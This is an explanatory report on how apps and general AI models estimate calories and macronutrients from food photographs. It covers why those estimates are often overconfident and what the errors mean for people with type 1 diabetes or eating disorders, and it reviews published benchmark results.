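# Overconfident nutrition estimates from food photographs, and the risk to patients

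## How an app turns a food photograph into a number

Image-based dietary assessment means estimating what a person has eaten from photographs of the food. Dietitians and researchers have long relied on people's own accounts instead, mainly the 24-hour recall (a report of the previous day's meals) and the food frequency questionnaire. Vinod and Zhu (2026), in *Food Portion Estimation*, note that such accounts are laborious and that people consistently under-report in them. A photograph takes a few seconds. The user points a phone at the plate, and the app returns calories, protein, fat and carbohydrate, usually as point estimates: single figures, such as "612 kcal", with no range around them. (A kilocalorie, or kcal, is the "calorie" of everyday speech.)

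Some of these estimates come from dedicated calorie apps, and others from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These chatbots run on vision-language models, which are AI models that take images and text and answer in text.

Figures for photo estimation alone are hard to find, but there are good ones for chatbot use. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half use chatbots. The full results from Pew Research Center (2026) show that 40% of those users, or 20% of all adults, get diet and fitness information from chatbots. The question did not mention photographs, so the share who photograph meals for a chatbot is presumably smaller. A Gallup survey in late 2025, which HealthDay (2026) reported, found that one in four US adults used AI for health information of any kind.

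Most of the available figures for dedicated apps are company totals. Cal AI, which is built around the camera, passed 15 million downloads in under two years, according to The Next Web's *MyFitnessPal acquires Cal AI, the viral calorie-tracking app built by teens*. Its new owner, MyFitnessPal (2026), reports over 280 million members of its own. These totals are cumulative, so they do not show how many people still use an app or how many use its camera.

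### Three steps from picture to nutrients

Most systems recognise the foods, estimate the amount of each, and convert those amounts to nutrients using a food composition table. *CP-BayesNE* lists much the same steps, but treats finding food in the image as a separate step before naming it.

The app first uses segmentation to mark the pixels that belong to each food. A classifier, a network trained on many labelled pictures, then names each region, such as rice, chicken or sauce. Vinod and Zhu regard classification in general as a mature technology but consider food difficult to classify, because different foods can look alike (jelly and pasta sauce) and the same food can look very different from plate to plate.

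Estimating the amount is harder, because a photograph doesn't record depth. Developers have tried several ways to recover it. The user can put an object of known size, such as a coin, beside the plate. A depth sensor can measure distances directly. Two views from slightly different positions also give depth, by the formula Z = f·B/d, where Z is the distance to a point, f the focal length, B the distance between the two camera positions and d the shift of the point from one view to the other. A neural network trained on many pictures can also infer depth from a single one. This last method requires the least effort from the user and is the usual one in phone apps.

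*Reasoning-Driven Food Energy Estimation via Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tanabe and Yanai, 2025) describes a system of this last kind. One model draws a box around the dish, another separates food pixels from plate pixels, and a third estimates depth. The software multiplies the height of the food above the plate at each pixel by the area that pixel covers, then adds up the results to get a volume. Converting volume to grams requires a density, which varies a good deal even within one kind of food.

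In the last step, the app calculates the amount of each nutrient from the food's mass. A food composition table lists nutrients per 100 g, so the app divides the mass in grams by 100 and multiplies by the table value. The standard American table is the Food and Nutrient Database for Dietary Studies (FNDDS). In *Open-KNEAD*, Coburn, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a version of it with about 5,400 entries for AI systems.

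Here is one plate taken through all three steps. The values are round ones, chosen for illustration.

| Food | Volume (cm³) | Density (g/cm³) | Mass (g) | kcal per 100 g | Energy (kcal) | Carbohydrate per 100 g (g) | Carbohydrate (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooked rice | 225 | 0.8 | 180 | 130 | 234 | 28 | 50.4 |
| Chicken | 120 | 1.0 | 120 | 165 | 198 | 0 | 0 |
| Sauce | 120 | 1.0 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 8 | 9.6 |
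| Whole plate | | | 420 | | 612 | | 60.0 |

Errors in the volume and density of a single food multiply. If both are 10% too high for the rice, its mass is 21% too high (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21), and so are its calories and carbohydrate. Errors in different foods add, so an overestimate of one food can cancel an underestimate of another. For example, if the app estimates 220 g of rice and 85 g of sauce, the total is still 612 kcal to the nearest whole number, but the carbohydrate is 68 g instead of 60 g. A correct calorie figure therefore doesn't show that the carbohydrate figure is correct.

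### Separate steps or a single answer

Some specialised systems carry out the steps with separate components. The smartphone system goFOOD, for example, combines detection, segmentation, recognition and three-dimensional reconstruction, according to *Artificial intelligence-driven food and nutrition systems*. Others skip some of the steps. FoodLog matches the photograph to a database of foods with known values, a method that *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images* contrasts with estimating nutrition from appearance. In *Advancing Food Nutrition Estimation via Visual-Ingredient Feature Fusion*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a network that takes the picture and a list of ingredients and outputs calories, fat, carbohydrate and protein without first estimating volume or mass.

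A vision-language model can do everything in one answer. The user sends a photograph and asks for the calories, and the model replies with a figure. It may also write out the foods and their weights in a list that looks like the table above. But unless other software has measured a volume or looked up a food, the model has produced those weights in the same way as the rest of its text. *Food-R1* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write such steps: ingredients first, then quantities, then the energy of each ingredient and the total. The steps let a reader see where an estimate went wrong, but the quantities are still not measurements.

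Hybrid systems restore some of the separate steps. When Tanabe and Yanai added their computed volume to the prompt for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, its calorie estimates improved on every measure they used. *Improving Image-Based Nutrition Estimation Through Multimodal Food-Item Verification and Recovery* (2026) adds a check for missed foods before the system looks anything up. Coburn and colleagues have a model list the visible foods with their weights and match each to an FNDDS entry. For some cuisines, a further step adds ingredients that the dish typically contains. In their example meal, which contained 727 kcal, that step raised the estimate from 378 to 706 kcal. Most of the increase came from cooking oil, which the photograph did not show and the system added from general knowledge of recipes.

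Looking foods up in a nutrition table does not always make the total more accurate. Coburn and colleagues compared a single direct answer from Google's open model Gemma with a version in which the model picked the matching table entry for each food. The lookup reduced the average energy error from 122 to 111 kcal on American meals, but raised it from 155 to 184 kcal on Chinese meals and from 164 to 187 kcal on Australian meals. They attribute the Australian result to an American table being a poor fit for other cuisines. In every case, the lookup provides an item-by-item record that a dietitian can check.

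### Measures of error

Every test of these systems compares their estimates with a reference value. The best way to get this value is to weigh every ingredient. For example, a hypothetical app might estimate the calories in five meals and show a range of 50 kcal either side of each estimate, labelled as 90% certain to contain the true value.

| Meal | Reference (kcal) | Estimate (kcal) | Error (kcal) | Printed range (kcal) | Reference inside the range? |
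|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 430 | +30 | 380–480 | yes |
| B | 500 | 430 | −70 | 380–480 | no |
| C | 600 | 500 | −100 | 450–550 | no |
| D | 700 | 740 | +40 | 690–790 | yes |
| E | 800 | 650 | −150 | 600–700 | no |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. Here it is (30 + 70 + 100 + 40 + 150) / 5 = 78 kcal. Researchers often divide it by the average reference value, here 600 kcal, which gives a percentage error of 13%. Bias is the average error with the plus and minus signs kept. Here it is −50 kcal, so the app underestimates on average. Real apps can have a larger bias. HealthDay reported that when researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested four popular apps on weighed meals, all four underestimated by 250 to 345 kcal on average.

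A developer who knows the bias can correct for it, but the gain may be small. Adding 50 kcal to every estimate in the table removes the bias but only lowers the MAE from 78 to 68 kcal, because most of the error differs from meal to meal.

An MAE is also only as reliable as its reference values. Food-R1 reached an impressive MAE of 43 kcal on its developers' own test set, but the calorie labels in that set had passed a plausibility check by another AI model, which is much weaker assurance than weighing the food on a kitchen scale.

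Accuracy is closeness to the true value, and precision is closeness of repeated estimates to each other. Suppose meal C contains 600 kcal, and an app given the same photograph of it five times returns 490, 495, 500, 505 and 510 kcal. The usual measure of precision is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the repeats divided by their mean. The CV here is 1.6%, so the app is very precise, but its average is 100 kcal too low. A second app returns 480, 560, 600, 640 and 720 kcal for the same photograph. Its average is exactly right, but its CV is 15%, and a user who submits the photograph once could get any of the five estimates.

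The remaining measures concern how a system reports its own reliability. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of estimates that are right. If an app labels its figures "90% confident", nine in ten should be right under some rule, such as falling within 10% of the reference value. Only meals A and D in the table meet that rule, so the app would be right 40% of the time. A prediction interval is a range meant to hold the true value with a stated probability, and coverage is the share of cases in which it does. The printed ranges are meant to have 90% coverage, but they hold the true value for only two of the five meals, or 40%. Five meals are too few to judge a real app.

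### Overconfidence

Overconfidence is stated or implied precision greater than the accuracy found when somebody checks the estimates. With food photographs it takes three forms.

One output format is a single point estimate, such as "612 kcal". It comes with no stated uncertainty, so nobody can score it for calibration or coverage, yet its digits suggest a precision of one kilocalorie. Food labels also print single figures, and users may know that an app is estimating, but they still cannot tell whether the figure is likely to be off by 20 kcal or by 300, which is what matters for many purposes.

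An app may also show high confidence scores, as percentages or words such as "high", beside estimates that are wrong more often than the scores imply. These scores are also easy to misread, because a classifier's 95% may refer only to the name of the food. The system can correctly identify rice but badly misjudge how many grams are on the plate.

A range can also be too narrow, like those in the table. This form of overconfidence is the easiest to test, because the true value can be checked against the range. A range should be judged by its width as well as its coverage, since "0 to 3,000 kcal" would cover nearly every meal but help nobody.

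### Who depends on the figures

Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease that destroys the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas, and people who have it must take insulin every day to control their blood glucose. Carbohydrate is the part of a meal that raises glucose most directly. Carbohydrate counting means estimating the grams in a meal in order to set the insulin dose for it, and Housni, Shulkin and colleagues, in *Designing a Carbohydrate Counting App for Young Adults With Type 1 Diabetes*, describe it as part of the recommended treatment. The conversion uses a personal insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, the grams that one unit of insulin covers. At a ratio of 1:10, the 60 g on the example plate call for 6 units. The full calculation adds a correction for the glucose level before the meal:

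dose = carbohydrate / grams per unit + (current glucose − target glucose) / fall in glucose per unit

If a patient's glucose is 9 mmol/L, the target is 6 and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 3, the correction is 1 unit, which brings the total dose to 7. If the app had estimated the carbohydrate at 80 g, the dose would have been 9 units. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, which is blood glucose low enough to do harm. Automated insulin delivery, in which a pump adjusts insulin from continuous glucose readings, reduces the effect of such errors, but users usually still have to tell the system about their meals.

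People also make these errors without an app. Housni and colleagues cite a study in which 43.6% of adolescents miscounted carbohydrate by 10 to 20 g, or one to two units of insulin at a ratio of one unit per 10 g, so a photo estimate could be imperfect and still help. AJMC (2024) reported a survey of people with type 1 diabetes and their caregivers in which only 16% used nutrition apps regularly, but 78% were willing to adjust insulin doses on an app's suggestion. DTN UK, a British diabetes technology group, says that general language models cannot safely recommend doses.

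Eating disorders are mental illnesses centred on food and often on weight and body shape. People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat until their weight is seriously low, and they typically have an intense fear of gaining weight. People with bulimia nervosa have episodes of eating large amounts without a sense of control, and try to undo them by, for example, vomiting, fasting or exercising excessively. Binge-eating disorder involves similar episodes without the regular attempts to compensate. People with avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder (ARFID) also eat too little or too narrow a range of foods, but for other reasons, such as the texture of food or a fear of choking. Many patients don't fit any of these descriptions exactly, and many are not underweight. A person who restricts by counting calories may treat an app's calorie count as a daily limit, so an error in the count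 changes how much they eat.

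## What a photograph cannot show

The calculation for the example plate can be written as one formula, which adds up volume × density × energy per gram over the foods:

E = Σ Vᵢ × ρᵢ × eᵢ

Here Vᵢ, ρᵢ and eᵢ are the volume, density and energy per gram of food i. A photograph records only light from the surfaces that face the camera, so the system has to infer all three.

### Absolute size

A camera turns an object of width S at distance Z into an image of width f·S/Z, where f is the focal length. If S and Z both double, the image width stays the same. Vinod and Zhu give the example of a small pizza close to the camera, which can look exactly like a large pizza further away. Finding the true size requires either an object of known size in the scene or knowledge of how big such foods usually are.

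Small errors in length become large errors in volume, because volume grows with the cube of length. Overestimating every length by 10% makes the volume 33% too high (1.1³ = 1.33), and underestimating every length by 10% makes it 27% too low. Networks that infer depth from one picture can be wrong by far more than 10%. *Reference-Free Food Volume Estimation from Egocentric Stereo Video* (Kumar, Vinod and Zhu, 2026) reports that one such network, tested on close-up views of plated food, placed an apple two to three times too far away. If such an estimate is used uncorrected, doubling the distance doubles every length and makes the volume eight times too large.

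Besides coins, *Advancements in Using AI for Dietary Assessment Based on Food Images* lists patterned cards, chopsticks, the user's thumb and grains of rice as objects that can supply the scale. Plates and cutlery could also supply it with no effort from the user, and *Implicit-Scale 3D Reconstruction for Multi-Food Volume Estimation from Monocular Images* (2026) offers a benchmark of ten scenes that include them for this purpose. However, plates vary in size. The plate in *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* was 24.3 cm across. A system that treated it as a 27 cm plate would overestimate lengths by 11% and volumes by 37%.

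General models may also use size markers poorly. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Multimodal Models for Nutrition Analysis* (Coburn, He and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 806 photographs of weighed meals, each with a size marker. The four commercial models' energy estimates were still off by 166 to 211 kcal on average. Telling all eight models to list the visible size references only reduced their average portion error from about 383 to 376 g. Because every photograph included a marker, the study cannot show how much the marker itself helped.

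Some evidence indicates that models rely on typical portions instead. In *A Japanese-Dietitian Prompt Systematically Shifts Portion Estimates in LLM-Based Nutrient Estimation*, a prompt that cast the model as a Japanese dietitian lowered estimates by 15 to 20 percentage points on average. The photographs were the same, and the balance between protein, fat and carbohydrate hardly changed, which suggests that the prompt changed how much food the model assumed was there.

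Marchetti, Capezzone and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Vision–Language Models for Food Image Recognition and Portion Size Estimation*, tested this reliance more directly. They photographed 200 meals, mostly in a university canteen, and weighed all 870 items. They compared the models with a simple predictor that did not use the picture and gave each food its typical weight. Its average error was 35 g, and no model did better on the items it recognised. The comparison favoured the predictor, because it was given the name of every food and because canteen portions are unusually uniform. But the models were also weak at telling a large portion of a food from a small one. Among those that could do so at all, the correlation between estimated and true weight within a food was only 0.13 to 0.25. The eight models the researchers examined most closely all underestimated the largest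 quarter of portions. The median serving of water was about 330 g, but nearly every estimate was 200 or 250 g.

### Hidden surfaces and layers

Even when the scale is right, a photograph shows only the outside of the food. Vinod and Zhu list the underside, the filling of a burrito and the layers of a lasagne among the hidden parts, and say that models often underestimate piled food as a result.

Estimates can also be too high. The software that Tanabe and Yanai built uses the height of the food above the plate, so it counts the empty space under the curved sides of a round food as food. If the food covers the lowest part of the dish, the software may also use the wrong level as the surface of the plate.

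According to Vinod and Zhu, depth sensors that project infrared patterns often fail on shiny or transparent surfaces such as soup, and work poorly outdoors. The lidar scanners in some phones smooth over rice and nuts, so the gaps between the pieces count as solid food.

### Density and composition

Two foods of the same size can have very different weights. Vinod and Zhu compare a fluffy croissant with a dense bagel. A 250 cm³ pastry would weigh 50 g at a density of 0.2 g/cm³ and 100 g at 0.4 g/cm³, and the calories would double with the weight. Surface texture gives some indication of density, but trained models still misjudge unusually dense and unusually light foods.

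A food's energy per gram depends on ingredients that may not be visible, such as oil absorbed in the pan, butter in mashed potato, or sugar in a sauce. Whole and skimmed milk look much alike in a glass. Fat causes the largest calorie errors because it has about 9 kcal per gram, compared with 4 for carbohydrate and protein, and consumer apps tend to undercount it. One tablespoon of oil weighs about 13.5 g and adds about 120 kcal but no carbohydrate, so it matters less for carbohydrate counting. A tablespoon of sugar adds only about 50 kcal, but its 12 to 13 g of carbohydrate require more than one unit of insulin at a ratio of 1 unit per 10 g.

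Recipes and brands vary too. Type1Better's *Can AI count your carbs?* summarises a test by Tecce and colleagues in which ChatGPT received a meal's name, a photograph and a partial list of ingredients. Its carbohydrate estimates were off by an average of just under 8% for packaged foods and 28% for other meals. A likely reason is that packaged products have a fixed recipe and a published carbohydrate content, while home-made dishes vary from cook to cook.

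Food composition tables and labels have errors of their own. A table lists an average, and a particular steak may be fattier. Under US labelling rules, a package's calorie figure is unlawful only if the food contains over 20% more calories than the label states. For a label that gives 30 g of carbohydrate per 100 g, European Union guidance allows an error of 20% in either direction, so the true figure could be from 24 to 36 g.

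These errors also affect the reference values that researchers use to test apps. Researchers may weigh the ingredients, but they usually still take the nutrients per gram from a table or label. If the app uses the same table, it shares the error and the test cannot detect it.

Finally, a photograph taken before a meal cannot show how much of it the person will eat. The nutrition experts in *Opportunities to design better computer vison-assisted food diaries* often found the amount eaten the hardest thing to judge from clients' photographs, and one suggested taking pictures before and after the meal. If someone leaves a quarter of a 612 kcal plate, even a perfect estimate of the plate overstates their intake by 153 kcal.

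### An error budget

An error budget shows how these errors combine. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the typical error is 25% in volume, 15% in density and 10% in energy per gram. If the three are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.31

The typical error in energy is therefore about 31%, or 190 kcal on a 612 kcal plate. An error of about 8% in length is enough to cause the assumed volume error, so the assumption is not extreme.

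Squaring gives the largest error most of the weight, so improving the smaller ones achieves little:

| Change to the estimate | Combined error |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Energy per gram known exactly | 29% |
| Density known exactly | 27% |
| Volume error halved | 22% |
| Volume known exactly | 18% |
| Food weighed, so volume and density no longer matter | 10% |

When a plate holds several foods, the errors in their estimates can cancel, but a wrong scale affects every food in the same direction. The rice, chicken and sauce on the example plate have 234, 198 and 180 kcal. If all their errors were independent, the typical error for the whole plate would be about 110 kcal, or 18%. If the volume error is the same for all three foods and only the other errors are independent, the typical error is about 166 kcal, or 27%.

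Unseen oil needs separate treatment because leaving it out always lowers the estimate. If the plate also contains a tablespoon of oil that the system missed, the true total is 732 kcal, and the estimate is 16% too low even with no other errors. Random errors partly average out over a week of meals, but the error from missing oil does not if the person cooks with it every evening.

### What a better model could fix

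Two plates of vegetables can look identical in a photograph even if one was cooked with one tablespoon of oil and the other with two, a difference of 120 kcal. A model that returns one figure for that photograph must be wrong by at least 60 kcal for one of the plates, however good it is. Misnaming a food is a different kind of error, because the photograph may well contain enough detail to name it correctly.

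Most sources of error have a part that a better model could remove and a part that requires more information:

| Source of error | What a better model could do with one photograph | What would supply the missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or misnamed food | Recognise it, if it is visible | A correction by the user |
| Absolute size | Make better use of plates and cutlery | A marker, a second view with known camera positions, a depth sensor or a weight |
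| Hidden layers | Assume a typical shape and filling | A description and a weight |
| Density | Judge texture better | A weight |
| Oil, sugar, type of milk | Assume a typical recipe | The recipe, or a question to the user |
| Brand | Read a visible label | A barcode |
| Tables and labels | Choose a better entry | Laboratory analysis |
| Leftovers | Nothing, from a picture taken before the meal | A second picture afterwards |

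Better models can make estimates more accurate. *Size Matters* (2026) reports a system that recovers the real size of food from a single image and had lower errors than every method it was compared with. Its estimates for small, medium and large portions were distributed much like the true volumes. This is encouraging, but two distributions can match even when many individual estimates are wrong.

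Extra processing of the same photograph has a more mixed record. In Tanabe and Yanai's test, adding a computed volume lowered GPT-4o's average error only from 82.7 to 78.8 kcal and raised the older GPT-4V's from 80.7 to 83.8 kcal. In their work on Open-KNEAD, Coburn and colleagues found that neither depth inferred from a single photograph nor the area of the food in the picture could be used to determine its mass. The correlation between area and mass was −0.02, practically zero.

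### Tests that added a view or some text

Vinod, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Stereo-Typical Estimator*, tested both kinds of extra information on 102 foods with known volumes. From one image, GPT-5's average error was 92 mL. Adding a second image from a different position reduced it to 71 mL. Adding the food's name to the single image instead barely changed the average error, to 91 mL, but cut the average percentage error from 199% to 54%. An error of a given volume is a larger percentage of a small food, so the name probably prevented some very large overestimates of small items.

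More careful measurement gives more accurate volume estimates. Kumar and colleagues had a wearer of camera glasses walk two full circles around each plate, and computed depth from the two front cameras and their known positions. Without a marker, the average volume error was 9.1%, and every estimate was within 13% of the true volume. However, the test covered only five foods, all of which sat still on the plate, and few people would walk around their plate twice at a meal. The method also measures only volume, so density and ingredients remain unknown.

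Text can supply ingredients that a photograph does not show. In *NutriVision* (2026), a trained network estimated nutrient content from a photograph, depth data and a list of ingredients. Removing the list raised the error by 19 percentage points for fat and 21 for protein, while removing the depth data made almost no difference. The researchers did not retrain the network after each removal, and they caution against concluding that depth is uninformative.

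A little context modestly improves general models' estimates. In the 2025 benchmark by Coburn and colleagues, adding some combination of the foods' names, the place and the time of day lowered the commercial models' errors by 12 to 41 kcal. The researchers reported the best combination for each model, so users should expect somewhat smaller gains.

### The ChatGPT-5 context study

Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5*, separated the effects of different kinds of information more fully. They used 195 dishes: 96 from the recipe site Allrecipes, 74 from SNAPMe (a collection of meal photographs taken by US participants), and 25 that nutritionists had prepared and weighed. The pictures from SNAPMe and those of the nutritionists' dishes included a reference object.

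The researchers used the ordinary ChatGPT website and started a new chat for each estimate. They asked for the energy, protein, fat and carbohydrate of each food and of the whole dish, at four levels of context. The first was the photograph alone. The second added details that are hard to see: the type and amount of fat and sweetener, the fat content of dairy products, and the type of meat. At the third level, ChatGPT received the photograph with a full list of ingredients and their amounts, and at the fourth it received the list without the photograph. The mean absolute errors were:

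| Information given to ChatGPT-5 | Energy (kcal) | Protein (g) | Carbohydrate (g) | Fat (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 123 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| Photograph and hard-to-see details | 92 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| Photograph and full ingredient list | 53 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Full ingredient list only | 67 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 5.3 |

The second level mainly improved the fat estimates, as one would expect if hidden fat was a large part of the problem. The protein and carbohydrate estimates improved substantially only when the model also received the amounts of all the ingredients. With the full list, the energy error was less than half its size with the photograph alone.

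The photograph still seems to have helped somewhat. Without it, ChatGPT's responses sometimes showed uncertainty about whether the listed weights referred to raw or cooked food. But on the SNAPMe dishes, the list alone did slightly better, with an error of 43 kcal compared with 46 kcal for the list and photograph together.

The reference values are a weakness of the study. Allrecipes figures often did not match the portion in the picture, and some SNAPMe entries contained wrong quantities or ingredients. For a recipe-site dish, the ingredient list and the reference value also come from the same recipe, so the list may bring the estimate closer to the recipe but not to the food in the picture. The 25 home-prepared dishes avoid most of these problems because the nutritionists measured what they served. The main finding is still supported by these dishes, which provide the best data. Their error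 fell from 75 kcal with the photograph alone to 29 kcal with the photograph and the list.

The researchers also told ChatGPT not to make assumptions. That instruction may have made it less likely to allow for ingredients that were probably present but not visible, and so worsened the photograph-only result.

Carbohydrate estimates follow a similar pattern in the test that Type1Better summarises. ChatGPT and Gemini had errors of 35 to 45% when given only a name and a photograph, and around 13% when given a full list of ingredients and weights.

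### Guessing from typical recipes

A capable model might not need the oil to be visible, because it can recognise a stir-fry and include the usual amount of oil in its estimate.

Adding a typical amount of oil to every estimate can work well on average. Suppose ten portions of a dish look the same, but eight contain one tablespoon of oil, one contains none and one contains three. Ignoring the oil causes an average error of 132 kcal. Adding one tablespoon to every estimate reduces that to 36 kcal. But the estimate is then 120 kcal too high for the person who used no oil, whose estimate was previously correct, and still 240 kcal too low for the person who used three tablespoons.

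Open-KNEAD's step for adding typical hidden ingredients provides a direct test. With one version of Gemma, Coburn and colleagues found the following average energy errors:

| Meals | Visible foods only (kcal) | With typical hidden ingredients (kcal) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 169 | 139 |
| American | 110 | 210 |
| Australian | 199 | 309 |

The step improved estimates for the Chinese dishes, where the system had been missing a lot of cooking oil, but made estimates for the other two groups much worse by adding fat that was not there. Even on the Chinese dishes, the benefit depended on the model. A larger version of Gemma went from underestimating by 98 kcal on average to overestimating by 94.

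The researchers therefore used the step only for cuisines where hidden fat is common. They also tried deciding meal by meal whether to use it, but this did no better than the rule based on cuisine. That rule cannot identify a cook who uses far more or far less oil than usual. Asking the user about cooking fat could, though it takes away some of the convenience of a photograph.

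## General AI models tested against weighed meals

Several groups have measured the combined effect of these errors by giving general AI models photographs of meals with known contents. The models they tested date from 2023 to the first half of 2026, and those from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest.

### Models from 2023 and 2024

Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues in Gothenburg took 52 photographs of plain meals and single foods for *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation*. Most of the meals combined rice, pasta or potatoes with a protein food and a vegetable, and came in small, medium and large sizes. In September 2024 they gave every photograph to ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The prompt told the models to judge size from other objects in the picture and not only from typical servings. The models had failed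 to tell the portion sizes apart with shorter prompts.

The average energy error was 36% for both ChatGPT and Claude, and 64% for Gemini. On average, Gemini's estimates were 65 kcal too high, ChatGPT's were 10 kcal too low, and Claude's were 19 kcal too low. The differences for ChatGPT and Claude were small enough to be due to chance.

All three models underestimated more as portions grew. For every extra 100 kcal in a meal, ChatGPT's estimate rose by only about 55 kcal, Gemini's by 59 and Claude's by 66. ChatGPT estimated the weight of one large lentil curry at 255 g, but it weighed 480 g.

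Some of this tendency to estimate close to a typical portion is sensible, because it keeps the average error down when a picture gives only weak evidence of size. If an estimator makes the best use of weak evidence, the expected rise in its estimates for each extra kcal in the meal equals the square of their correlation with the true values. ChatGPT's correlation was 0.73, which gives an expected rise of 0.73² = 0.53, or 53 kcal for every extra 100 kcal in the meal. A simple correction would therefore gain little, and people who regularly eat large meals would still get figures that are usually too low.

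*An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs* (O'Hara, Kent and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with ChatGPT-4. The researchers weighed and photographed 38 meals typical of the Irish diet in three sizes, for a total of 114 photographs. On average, small meals weighed 408 g, and ChatGPT estimated 431 g. Medium meals weighed 581 g, and it estimated 426 g, slightly less than for the small ones. Large meals weighed 798 g, and it estimated 530 g. The researchers uploaded all the pictures of one size in a single chat, so earlier pictures may have influenced later answers.

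ChatGPT's weight estimates were about 22% too low overall, but its calorie estimates differed from the true content by only 0.1%. The most likely explanation is that it assumed too many calories per gram, and the two errors cancelled. It still underestimated 11 of the 16 nutrients.

*Accuracy of AI-Based Nutrient Estimation from Standardized Hospital Meal Images* (2026) reports much better results. Researchers in Hiroshima tested ten AI tools on 15 weighed hospital meals, photographed from directly above. The three best tools (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a dedicated app called Foodita) had an average energy error under 50 kcal and a bias between −1% and −3%. ChatGPT came within 10% of the true energy for 11 of the 15 meals. All three overestimated fat, by 24 to 30% on average.

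There are two reasons to discount the calorie results. The researchers picked the three tools for their performance on the same 15 meals, which favours any tool that did well by chance. The hospital also designed its meals to contain about 600 kcal each, so an app that always estimated 600 kcal might have done well too. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the best here but clearly the worst in Gothenburg, which suggests that small tests rank models unreliably.

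In *Customized multimodal Diabot-GPT-4o*, by Chen, Chang and colleagues, 57 young adults in Taiwan kept weighed records of their everyday food for three days, which yielded 714 photographs. Ordinary GPT-4o recognised 59% of the foods from the images alone, and a version customised for dietary assessment recognised 74%. When the customised version also received the names of the foods, its energy and fat estimates were within 10% of the records, and its carbohydrate estimates were within 20%. These margins apply to averages over many photographs, and single estimates could be much further off.

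### Newer models

In *Benchmarking and Improving Foundation Model Dietary Estimates from Meal Images*, Mu, Sun and He (2025) tested seven models released in 2025 or shortly before. They weighed the parts of 78 meals and photographed the meals with iPhones. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had calorie errors of 41 to 42%.

The researchers then gave the models the weight of each meal. Gemini's carbohydrate error fell from 57% to 20%, so most of it had come from misjudging the amount of food. In a related study, *Text-based nutrient estimation by large language models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, in text, for the nutrients in 100 g of each of 299 Chinese foods, and the energy figures agreed very well with the standard Chinese table. But in the test by Mu and colleagues, the weights did little to improve the calorie and fat estimates, and the models still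 had to estimate how much fat each dish contained.

The largest test of recent models is *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images*, which Nakagawa and Yamamoto published in June 2026. They gave three Claude models photographs of 691 Japanese cafeteria dishes, 1,463 American meals and about 1,000 packaged products. Median energy errors on the Japanese dishes were 52% for the small Haiku 4.5, 36% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% for Opus 4.6. On the American meals they were 39%, 34% and 33%. Opus cost five times as much to run as Sonnet, so the extra money bought very little accuracy on meals. The median errors for Opus were:

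| | Japanese dishes | American meals | Packaged products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 35% | 33% | 14% |
| Protein | 38% | 38% | 22% |
| Carbohydrate | 47% | 36% | 20% |
| Fat | 55% | 44% | 33% |
| Salt | 45% | 52% | 34% |

Packaged products look easiest partly because the models only had to estimate nutrients per 100 g, not how much food was there.

The reference values are less reliable than in the smaller studies. Dietitians calculated the values for the Japanese dishes from recipes, the American values come from the participants' own food records, and the values for packaged foods come from the manufacturers. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the reference values. The paper reports a slightly lower energy error for Sonnet (117 kcal) than Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues found for ChatGPT-5 (123 kcal), but the two studies used largely different dishes, so this does not show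 which model is better.

Nakagawa and Yamamoto also compared two prompts on packaged products. When the prompt led the model to look for a nutrition label, Sonnet gave no figure for 298 of 300 products, since the pictures mostly showed the front of the pack. Haiku gave a figure for all 300, and 18% of its figures were 280 kcal. The researchers see Sonnet's blanks as a sign that it recognises when it lacks information, but it may have been following the prompt. When they told Sonnet to ignore text and estimate by eye, it gave figures for nearly everything, including dishes it badly misjudged.

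In September 2026 Nakagawa and Yamamoto published a follow-up that tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and also measured whether the estimates were too high or too low. On average, they were 35 kcal too high for the Japanese dishes, which were small (median 168 kcal), and 13 kcal too low for the American meals (median 273 kcal). The larger American meals accounted for most of the underestimation.

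*Improving Image-Based Nutrition Estimation Through Multimodal Food-Item Verification and Recovery* covers two open models from 2026, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Their direct estimates were off by an average of 119 and 139 kcal for Nutrition5k, a public collection of weighed plates, and by 168 and 166 kcal for ACETADA, a collection from an Australian feeding study. These averages exclude pictures in which an AI check suspected that the system had missed some food, so they may slightly understate the error. Nutrition5k's labels also omit some ingredients.

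In the same paper, working item by item on ACETADA reduced Gemma's average weight error from 218 to 141 g but raised its calorie error from 168 to 177 kcal. Qwen showed the same pattern. As with the Irish meals, errors in weight and in calories per gram had probably been cancelling out, so reducing the weight error alone did not improve the calorie estimates.

In *Validity and Reliability of Photo-Based AI Estimates of Meal Calories and Macronutrients*, Puell, Joshi and colleagues tested the newest commercial models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on only 20 weighed meals, each photographed beside a US quarter. No model's average estimate differed significantly from the reference values, but the errors on individual meals were large and varied.

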